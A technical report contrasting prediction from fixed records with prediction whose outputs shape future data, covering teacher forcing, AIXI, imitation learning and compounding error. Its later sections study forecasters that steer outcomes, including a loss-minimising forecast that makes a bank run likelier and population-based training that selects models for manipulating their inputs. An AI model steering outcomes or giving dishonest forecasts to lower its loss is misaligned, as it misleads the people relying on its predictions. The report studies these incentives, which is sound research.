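# Static and dynamical sequence prediction: what training on fixed data leaves out about the consequences of actions

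## Two kinds of prediction problem: futures that ignore the model and futures that depend on it

In static sequence prediction, the model forecasts a sequence that its outputs do not affect. A weather forecast, for example, does not change tomorrow's weather. In dynamical sequence prediction, the model's outputs change what comes next, so the model has to act as well as predict, as a chess program or a robot does. Developers often train a model on the first task and then use it for the second. For example, a language model learns from text that people have already written, and then runs programs and sends email. Researchers disagree about how much training on fixed data can teach a model about the consequences of actions.

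A log of a person driving can illustrate both tasks. It records the camera images and the driver's movements of the wheel and pedals at each moment. An engineer can train a model on the log to forecast the driver's actions, and can then connect the forecasts to the car's controls. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe both uses in *Shaking the foundations*. In the first, the model computes the probability of the driver's next action from everything that came before. In the second, it draws an action at random from those same probabilities, the car carries the action out, and the next forecast starts from a history that includes the model's own action and its effect. The model itself can be the same in both uses. Ortega and colleagues concluded that forecasting the driver well ensures driving well only under restrictive assumptions.

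The gap is large in practice. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment, four models planned the turn successfully in 86 to 95% of cases. When these four and two others drove through turns on their own in simulators built from real recordings, they passed 36% on average, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different turns, though the simulators applied the more lenient rule. A narrower measurement of a single model points the same way. Inside junctions, its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when it started from positions the human driver had reached, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by its own driving.

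### Predicting a record

A model can forecast any sequence one piece at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In a language model the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and next-token prediction means learning the factors on the right. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is about 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the losses along a record add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole record. The average loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's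 probabilities match the true ones, so exaggerated confidence raises it.

During training, the pieces to the right of each bar come from the record. Suppose the driver turned right at a crossing where the model gave a left turn 80%. The loss at that step is high, but the next input is still the recorded image of the right-hand street. This practice, called teacher forcing, trains each prediction on the correct earlier tokens rather than the model's own earlier outputs. It is efficient because every context is available in advance, so a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) can compute the losses at all positions in parallel. But because the contexts are already fixed, the model's outputs during training don't affect what it must predict next.

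The driver's log contains several prediction tasks, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) classifies by the model's inputs and what it has to predict. Predicting the next action from the history is behaviour cloning, supervised training of a policy to copy recorded expert actions. Predicting the next observation from the history and an action gives a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after a given action. Without the actions, the task is video prediction. If an engineer writes the log as one string of tokens, alternating between observations and actions, ordinary next-token prediction trains the policy and the world model together. A model trained to predict records can therefore learn more than what people do, because many of its targets are what happened after they acted.

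### Acting in an environment

The standard description of an acting agent is the Markov decision process. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations and, where there is one, a reward. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. An agent may not see the full state, as a driver does not see all the traffic, so in Zhu's more general version the policy uses the whole history of observations and actions.

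Return and immediate reward can favour different actions. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for every minute it moves freely. In the left lane, it moves freely for one minute and then gets stuck behind a lorry for three, for a return of 1. The right lane is slow for one minute and then clear for three, for a return of 3. Choosing the right lane takes either planning, which means choosing an action based on what it makes possible or impossible later, or a learned habit that has the same result.

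The formal difference between the two tasks lies in where the model appears. The probability of a particular course of events in the decision process is

p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

and the policy π is one of the factors. A change in the policy changes which states occur and how often. Expected log loss is an average over sequences from a source in which the model has no part, so a change in the model changes the score of each sequence and leaves the sequences alone. The two objectives have different gradients for this reason.

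In an intermediate case, the choice of action matters to the agent but doesn't affect what it is predicting. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses, which has no influence on the weather. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, shows that in such problems the agent can simply take the action with the lowest expected loss for each step, so it needs only a good forecast and a table of losses. Lookahead becomes necessary when the action alters later states.

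### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An older version of the contrast comes from the mathematics of universal prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict a sequence from an unknown source. His method, Solomonoff induction, takes a weighted average of the forecasts of all computable candidate sources. A source whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of roughly 2^−K, and candidates that gave the observed data a low probability lose weight. The average always gives a sequence at least the true source's probability multiplied by that source's starting weight. Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on log loss. If the true source has a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff's forecaster loses at most about 1,000 bits more in total than one that knew the true probabilities from the start, however long the sequence is. Its forecasts therefore converge to the true ones.

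All of this assumes that the sequence pays no attention to the forecaster. "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it," as Hutter puts it. His own theory, AIXI, dates from 2000 and keeps Solomonoff's average but changes what the candidates are. Each candidate now gives a probability of observations and rewards (together, percepts) given the actions taken, μ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ), where a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. With ξ for the weighted average of the candidates and r for the reward in each percept, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the outermost maximum in

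max over aₜ, Σ over xₜ, …, max over aₙ, Σ over xₙ of (rₜ + … + rₙ) · ξ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ)

The calculation works backward from the last step to the present. For every history that could precede the last step, it finds the best last action. It then averages over the percepts that could lead there, finds the best action for the step before, and so on. Hutter writes the calculation with losses to minimise. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the average ξ as a world model that the agent uses for planning.

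*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* separates problems by whether the system's output affects the environment. Problems where it has no effect, such as sequence prediction and classification, reduce to Solomonoff's theory, but games and optimisation do not. Hutter's agent, AIXI, is uncomputable, so it serves as a definition rather than a design, and its guarantees are weaker than Solomonoff's. Even for AIXI applied to plain sequence prediction, Hutter could prove only a weak error bound in a very limited setting. Part of the difficulty for any learner that acts is that its forecasts improve along the history that occurs, while actions it never takes produce no percepts to correct them.

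An agent could instead use Solomonoff's original predictor to forecast actions and percepts as a single sequence, without treating actions separately. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined this agent in about the simplest environment that reacts to actions, one in which each percept copies the action just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the predictor's probability for the copy fails to converge to one. AIXI's average avoids this failure because the copying environment is among its candidates and predicts perfectly whatever the actions are. In the joint version, candidates also gain and lose weight by how well they predict the actions. The failure is a worst case, since it requires actions chosen by an adversary, which a real agent may never produce. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a rescaled version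 of the same predictor does learn deterministic environments.

### Seeing an action and setting it

An action can be evidence about the circumstances that normally cause it. Suppose a log records 1,000 approaches to a junction. An ambulance was coming in 20 of them, and each time the driver heard the siren and braked. In another 20, the driver braked for some other reason. The log has no sound, so the siren is a latent variable, meaning it influenced the data but does not appear in it. A model that observes the driver braking should put the chance of an ambulance at 20 in 40, or 50%. If the model itself brakes without being able to hear the siren, the chance is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

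In causal notation, the second case is do(brake). An intervention, do(a), sets an action from outside, so the action is not evidence about its usual causes. The action still has its usual effects, so the car slows down under do(brake) just as it did in the log. The two probabilities would be equal if the log had included the siren, because the braking would then add no information about the ambulance. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model in an interactive setting should treat its own actions as interventions and the observations it gets back as evidence.

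### Other names for the contrast

The meanings of "static" and "dynamical" vary between sources. Hazan, Shalev Shwartz and Srebro (2025), in *Research Program*, use "static" for independent samples from an unchanging distribution and "dynamical" for any system with a state that evolves, including one that nobody controls. By their definition, a swinging pendulum is a dynamical system. In this report, predicting the next frame of a film of the pendulum is still static sequence prediction, because the forecast does not affect the pendulum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "static" for training on fixed datasets, as opposed to training in live simulators.

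The closest established terms are "passive" and "interactive", and there is also an intermediate case between them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes video prediction models that take no actions as input, those that predict the result of a series of controls fixed beforehand (the intermediate case), and those that accept new controls after each piece of feedback.

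Driving researchers classify tests as open-loop or closed-loop. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an open-loop test as one in which the model's actions do not affect future states, and a closed-loop test as one in which they do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test scores a policy on the states that the expert visited, and a closed-loop test on the states that the policy itself brings about. Yang and colleagues count NAVSIM's first version as open-loop because, although it simulates the model's plan for a few seconds, neither the other traffic nor the camera images respond to that plan.

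Some open-loop scores predict driving performance better than others. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently, though better test data and a better error measure brought the offline results closer to the driving results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and the driving score on a closed-loop benchmark, though the two scores ranked some methods differently. This is compatible with the failed turns that Gao and colleagues observed, because a test can rank eight systems almost correctly without showing that all of them fail at something simple.

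Offline and on-policy describe where the training data come from. Offline data come from a fixed log, while on-policy data come from the policy being trained and so change as it changes. This distinction is separate from the one between static and dynamical problems. For example, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log to train a policy for an environment that will react to the policy's actions.

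Types of machine learning differ in where the data come from and what the feedback contains. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich illustrate the difference between the two types with a person walking around looking for a mobile phone signal. A supervised learner would receive a list of places with the best spot marked in each. The walker receives only the signal strength where he is standing, so he has to try poor spots to find out that they are poor.

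| Method | Where the situations come from | What the feedback contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | A fixed collection of examples | The right answer for each example |
| Self-supervised learning, including next-token prediction | A fixed collection of records | The part of the record that the model had to predict |
| Behaviour cloning | Situations that an expert reached | The action that the expert took |
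| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed log of some other policy's behaviour | Rewards for the recorded actions |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | Situations that the learner's own actions bring about | Rewards for the actions it took, and nothing about the others |

Psychologists drew a similar distinction much earlier. In Pavlov's experiments, food followed the bell whatever the dog did, while in instrumental conditioning the animal's response helps determine what happens next. Barto and Dietterich also point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by rewarding a small loss, but that there is no general way to do the reverse. Rewards alone do not make a problem dynamical, because a program rewarded for labelling photographs correctly has no influence on which photograph comes next.

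### Three questions

Arguments about whether a model can learn to plan from prediction tend to conflate three questions: whether the training objective rewards good consequences, whether the data contain information about consequences, and whether the trained model represents that information and uses it when it acts.

When a model is trained on a driver's log, log loss gives it as much credit for forecasting a dangerous swerve as for forecasting a safe turn, provided that the driver made it. Zhu says that behaviour cloning likewise optimises agreement with the recorded actions rather than total reward, and has no explicit means of improving on the demonstrator. The log does contain information about the effects of actions, because the images that follow each movement of the wheel show what it did. Whether a model learns this is uncertain, because there may be simpler ways to score well.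 Gao and colleagues cite findings that on nuScenes, a common driving dataset, a model can score well on the usual measure, distance from the recorded path, by merely extrapolating the car's present motion.

The same three issues arise with text. Next-token prediction does not reward good outcomes, but Zhu notes that the training text contains many descriptions of actions and their results. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn what a person would say rather than what would happen. His objection is mainly about the data. As evidence about what models represent, Zhu cites a network that developed an internal representation of the board game Othello after training on move sequences, but cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what unfamiliar actions would cause.

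Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a yes on all three counts either. An agent rewarded for arriving early has an objective that depends on consequences, but if it never tries the side road, its data contain nothing about that road. It may also come to drive well through learned reactions, without internally predicting what its actions will do. The objective's formula is enough to show what it rewards. What a model can learn from the data depends on what the log left out, such as the siren, and only experiments on the trained model can establish what it represents and uses.

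## What a prediction loss counts and what a reward counts

Training changes a model's parameters, written θ, in small steps that improve its score, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. If the model gives an output y the probability π(y | x) in a situation x, then ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. Training on log loss and training on reward both use this quantity. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two gradients in matching notation. With signs chosen so that both point towards improvement, they are:

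- log loss: the average of ∇ log π(y | x), where y comes from the record
- reward: the average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where y comes from the model and R(x, y) is the reward it received

The formulas differ in who produced the output and in whether its result affects how much it counts.

The second formula is REINFORCE, which R. J. Williams published in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025) derive it in a few lines in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all outputs y. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient is also the average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own outputs, and a trainer can estimate it by sampling outputs and scoring them. Outputs that are never sampled contribute nothing to the estimate. Davis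 and Recht therefore point out that this kind of training makes no progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

For a whole episode, the logarithm turns the product of policy and environment factors into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. The trainer has to run the environment but needs no formula for it. The result, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives it, is the average over episodes of

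Σ over t of Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. In the earlier example of the two lanes, REINFORCE gives the choice of the right lane a weight of 3 and the choice of the left lane a weight of 1. Log loss gives a recorded choice of either lane a weight of 1. In a transformer, the loss on a later token can also change the computation at earlier positions, but it does not change which earlier token the model gets credit for.

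### Copying experts who usually choose the worse action

Suppose a record contains many decisions by experts who chose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. A succeeds in 30% of cases and B in 90%, and a success brings a reward of 1. A model that chooses B with probability q has these scores:

| Probability of B | Log loss on the record (bits) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
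| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 5.32 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.90 |

The best predictor copies the experts' proportions and earns 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes log loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data's probabilities and the model's, so copying the proportions minimizes the loss. The best policy always chooses B and earns 0.9, but its log loss is infinite because it gives no probability to what the experts did most of the time.

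If the model's single parameter is the log-odds of B, the step for log loss is proportional to 0.2 − q, and the step for reward is proportional to 0.6 · q(1 − q). At q = 0.2 the first expression is zero, so training on log loss stops there. The second is 0.096 at that point and positive for every q between 0 and 1, so reward training keeps pushing towards B.

More records of the same kind only make the copy more exact. The share of B in the sample will typically be about 4 percentage points away from 20% with 100 decisions, and about 0.4 points away with 10,000, but the reward settles at 0.42 in both cases. Having the model always take its most probable action lowers the reward to 0.3, because that action is A. The gap between the copy and the best policy is 0.6 times the experts' share of A, so copying experts who choose B 95% of the time earns 0.87, and copying experts who always choose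 B earns 0.9. When there are many different situations, the gap disappears if the experts chose the best action in each one and the model has access to the information they used to choose.

If the record includes outcomes, it can be used to train a better model, because it shows that B succeeds three times as often as A. One way is to train only on the successes. Successful choices of A make up 24% of all decisions and successful choices of B make up 18%, so the new model chooses B 43% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.56. Training again on the same successes changes nothing. But if each new model acts and the next is trained on the resulting successes, the odds of choosing B triple each round, and B's share rises to 69%, 87% and then 95%. Selecting successes produces the first gain, and the later gains also require new data from the model's own actions.

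Song and colleagues generalise this procedure by showing that pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations and several forms of reinforcement learning can all use one weighted likelihood loss, with different data and weights. REINFORCE, for example, fits the model to its own successful answers and gives more weight to questions that the model already answers well. They also trained a small language model on reasoning puzzles and found that mixing recorded text with the model's own answers gave higher accuracy than using them in separate stages, for the same total computation. Training on prediction and training on reward therefore do not require different learning algorithms.

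The two objectives have the same optimum if every question has one correct answer and the record contains it, because a model that predicts the record perfectly then also earns the highest reward. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods, including group-relative policy optimisation, optimise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. When that function is the logarithm and there is a single correct answer, this is the same as minimising ordinary log loss. When the record contains several answers to the same question, the objectives have different optima, even if the reward is for agreeing with the record. In the example above, a model rewarded for matching the experts would do best by always choosing A, which matches them 80% of the time, whereas copying their 80/20 split matches them only 68% of the time.

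### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also influence its own data. A bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss, which they call performative risk, is

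PR(θ) = the average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The parameters now appear twice, in the loss and in the source of the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Another model might do better on the data it would bring about, but we can't tell this from the current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

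Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The model sees a signal and forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ when the signal is on and 0.5 − θ when it is off. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the signal is on and 0.3 − 0.2θ when it is off, so a bolder forecast makes the coin more lopsided. With squared error as the loss, each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and towards 0.25. At 0.25 the model is stable, because its 75% forecast of heads when the signal is on matches how often heads comes up.

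The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts heads at 83%, but heads comes up 77% of the time. Its loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can lower its loss by fitting the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data, which they call steering. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss by 0.007 on the existing data and lowers it by 0.011 by changing the data.

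Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and its gradient must change by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2.

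Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, and jam it when the forecast is lower. A high forecast then prevents the jam, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0%. That causes a jam, and the next retraining raises the forecast to 100%.

Retraining can converge even when forecasts strongly influence what they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video site that promotes the videos it expects people to watch for longest. Suppose people watch a video for 1 minute because of its quality, plus 2 minutes for every minute in the forecast. Starting from zero, retraining gives forecasts of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing. A penalty on large forecasts can stop this growth. With a penalty of twice the squared forecast, the forecasts are 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and so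 on, approaching 1. This final forecast is still inaccurate, because it causes people to watch for 3 minutes. In Hardt's basic model, where the influence is equally strong for all videos, the forecasts end up proportional to quality, so the site ranks the videos correctly.

### Should a forecaster take its influence into account?

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient of performative risk into two terms. The first is the usual gradient of the loss, with the data held fixed. The second measures how a change in the parameters would shift the data towards cases with a higher or lower loss, and it has the form of REINFORCE with the loss in place of the reward. Ordinary retraining leaves out the second term. At the stable model in the coin example, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so a trainer who included both would keep increasing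 θ until the two terms cancelled at θ = 1/3.

Izzo and colleagues want to include both terms, because they think the purpose of training is to get the lowest loss after deployment. They estimate the second term from how the data changed after earlier versions of the model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, want forecasts that people can believe, and they show that the forecast with the lowest loss is often false. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. When they do, no proper scoring rule guarantees this.

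Their example is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run will match the forecast. A forecaster that minimises log loss and takes its influence into account would choose none of these. Under the formula, its best forecast is about 97%, which leads to a 94% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.36 bits. The honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. The loss measures only how well the forecast fits the outcome, so the forecaster would choose 97% even though publishing 10% would make a run much less likely.

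Accuracy alone does not solve this problem, since 90% is also an accurate forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate forecasts of social events can always be made efficiently, however the forecasts influence the data, but that such forecasts are often undesirable. Changing the loss can introduce other errors. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the kind of penalty that stabilises retraining, because it would make honest forecasts suboptimal even where forecasts have no influence.

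### The fixed-answer argument

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* explains why ordinary training on text does not reward self-fulfilling forecasts. When GPT-3 guesses the next word during training, someone has already written that word. The training program compares the guess with the word and adjusts the parameters. No guess could have changed the word, so training does not reward a guess for any influence it would have had on the world. The essay calls this "postdiction" because the model is guessing something that has already happened. The second term of the two-part gradient is zero because the data do not depend on θ.

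The same argument applies within a document. Under teacher forcing, a model cannot improve its later scores by choosing an early word that makes the rest easier to predict, because the later inputs come from the recorded text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a predictor "myopic" if it makes the best available prediction at each step and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

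The argument weakens when developers retrain a model on data that it has influenced. Each answer still exists before the update that uses it, but the model's earlier forecasts may have helped to produce that answer. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes investors who secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when the model forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Forecasts of rises therefore come true more often, and the model gradually stops forecasting falls, even though no update rewarded it for moving the market. The essay suggests including the investors' actions in the model's input so that it can learn why the prices rose.

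Retraining of this kind leads towards forecasts that come true, but it doesn't favour those that are easiest to get right. In the bank example, if each new forecast equals the frequency of runs that followed the last one, forecasts that start at 50% will drift down to 10%, and those that start at 70% will drift up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than minimising performative risk, because the forecasts are honest and the process doesn't select among them for low loss. The final forecast still depends on an arbitrary starting point.

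A version of this problem arises for language models when their own text enters the next training set. In Hardt's idealised analysis, a share λ of the new data comes from the latest model, and the rest has the same distribution as the original high-quality data. Each round of training multiplies the model's distance from that distribution by λ. Even when λ is 90%, the distance falls below a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. With no fresh data, the ideal learner does not change, but Hardt cites findings that real models trained repeatedly on generated text can degenerate.

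An incentive to steer does appear when developers select among models by how well they score after influencing their data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a model that repeatedly forecast two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best forecast for each was zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The experiment then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to give the inaccurate forecast, because those that gave it had lower errors later and so were kept. On a simulated news site,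 the same selection method improved accuracy faster and changed the users' interests faster.

Removing the incentive may not be enough either. Krueger and colleagues trained a program to play a game in which cooperating lowered its immediate reward but brought a reward one step later. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and set it to count only immediate rewards, with no selection among models. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so cooperation usually coincided with the reward for having cooperated before, and its estimates attributed that reward to the present action.

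A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* raised a similar doubt about predictors, arguing that training could produce a model that tries to influence the world even if no update rewards this, because such a model might be the simplest one that predicts well. The author replied that guessing fixed answers requires no planning in the real world, so a model without that ability should be simpler and score just as well. They disagreed about whether planning is an extra component that training could leave out, or whether it comes with the ability to model the world and search over strategies.

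## How errors accumulate when a model acts on its own outputs

Suppose a model is trained on a log of a skilled driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. The model learns what the driver does from there. When the model drives, it will sooner or later steer a little too far left. The next camera image shows the road from a position that is rare in the log, so the model's next action is less reliable. Another error takes the car somewhere even less familiar, and it may leave the road even though the model predicted the driver's actions almost perfectly. Robotics researchers call this compounding error. Language model researchers usually call the underlying mismatch exposure bias, because teacher forcing never exposes the model to its own outputs.

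*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a model learned to copy a human player's steering. Training on more laps by the same player did not make the model fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a model often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to one.

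### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If an episode has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the model's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT², as Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. With an error rate of ε at every step, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the model never gets back on track, so it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is

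Σ over t from 1 to T of (T − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)

Since (1 − ε)^(t−1) never exceeds 1, the sum is at most ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which is within the bound. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 4.9 steps for a 100-step episode and 18.8 steps for a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the model recovered immediately after each error, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

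Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert drives first, and the engineer trains a model on the recorded data. Then the model drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action he would have taken. The engineer adds these labels to the data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats. In Super Tux Kart, after 15 rounds with one lap of new data each, the model no longer fell off the track.

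DAgger's bound on the extra cost is uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the states the model reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The proof compares episodes in which the model controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the model one more step adds to the cost only if its action differs from the expert's. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u, so the total over T steps is at most uTε.

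If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays the same as episodes get longer, and the total error grows linearly. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, in which case the growth is quadratic again. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a model that can imitate the expert well across all the states collected. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, growth is still quadratic even if the learner can ask the expert for labels. In a state that never came up in training, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads.

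### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has applied similar reasoning to models that write one token at a time. A slide from a 2023 debate has the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong beyond repair, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, this is 36.6% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000, or about one answer in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

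A chain with two states, on track and off track, shows how much recovery matters. Suppose the model goes off track with probability 0.01 per step, as before, but now returns with probability 0.2 per step. In the long run, it is on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01) of the time, or about 95%.

| Step | Probability of no error so far | Probability of being on track |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95.2% |

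Each departure lasts five steps on average, and a run of 1,000 steps has about 48 steps off track. That number therefore grows linearly with the length of the run. LeCun's formula still gives the probability of a run with no errors, which matters if a single error is fatal, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The last column applies if the model can find and redo a mistaken calculation.

The chain's errors also cluster, because a step that follows a bad one is bad 80% of the time. A run that starts on track has a 37% chance of 100 flawless steps, since the clustering leaves long stretches without errors. If errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate of 4.8%, the chance would be 0.8%.

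The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful too. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite findings that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become more predictable as the text gets longer. If errors occurred only on these key tokens, at a rate of 1% each, a 1,000-token text with 50 key tokens would be correct 60% of the time. But if key tokens remained a fixed share of the text, the chance of a correct text would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. For the decay to be slower than exponential, as Arbuzov and colleagues predict, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the length of the text.

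The formula can support an optimistic conclusion even under LeCun's assumptions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). That length is about 69 steps when the error rate e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate, although the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

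### When longer episodes need no extra demonstrations

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how well a model does after training with log loss on n demonstrations. Since log losses add up along a record, this training fits the distribution of whole episodes. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance. If P and Q are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to each possible episode, then

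D²(P, Q) = Σ over episodes of (√P − √Q)²

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 2 when they have no episodes in common. Let R be the largest possible total reward in an episode. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that

expert's expected reward − model's expected reward ≤ 4R · D²(P, Q)

The bound does not include the length of the episode. The main step in the proof shows that the probability of at least one disagreement between the model and the expert in an episode is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because an episode without any disagreement is equally likely in both cases. The probability of a disagreement when the model acts can therefore be measured in the expert's episodes. This probability is at most 4D², and a disagreement reduces the total reward by at most R.

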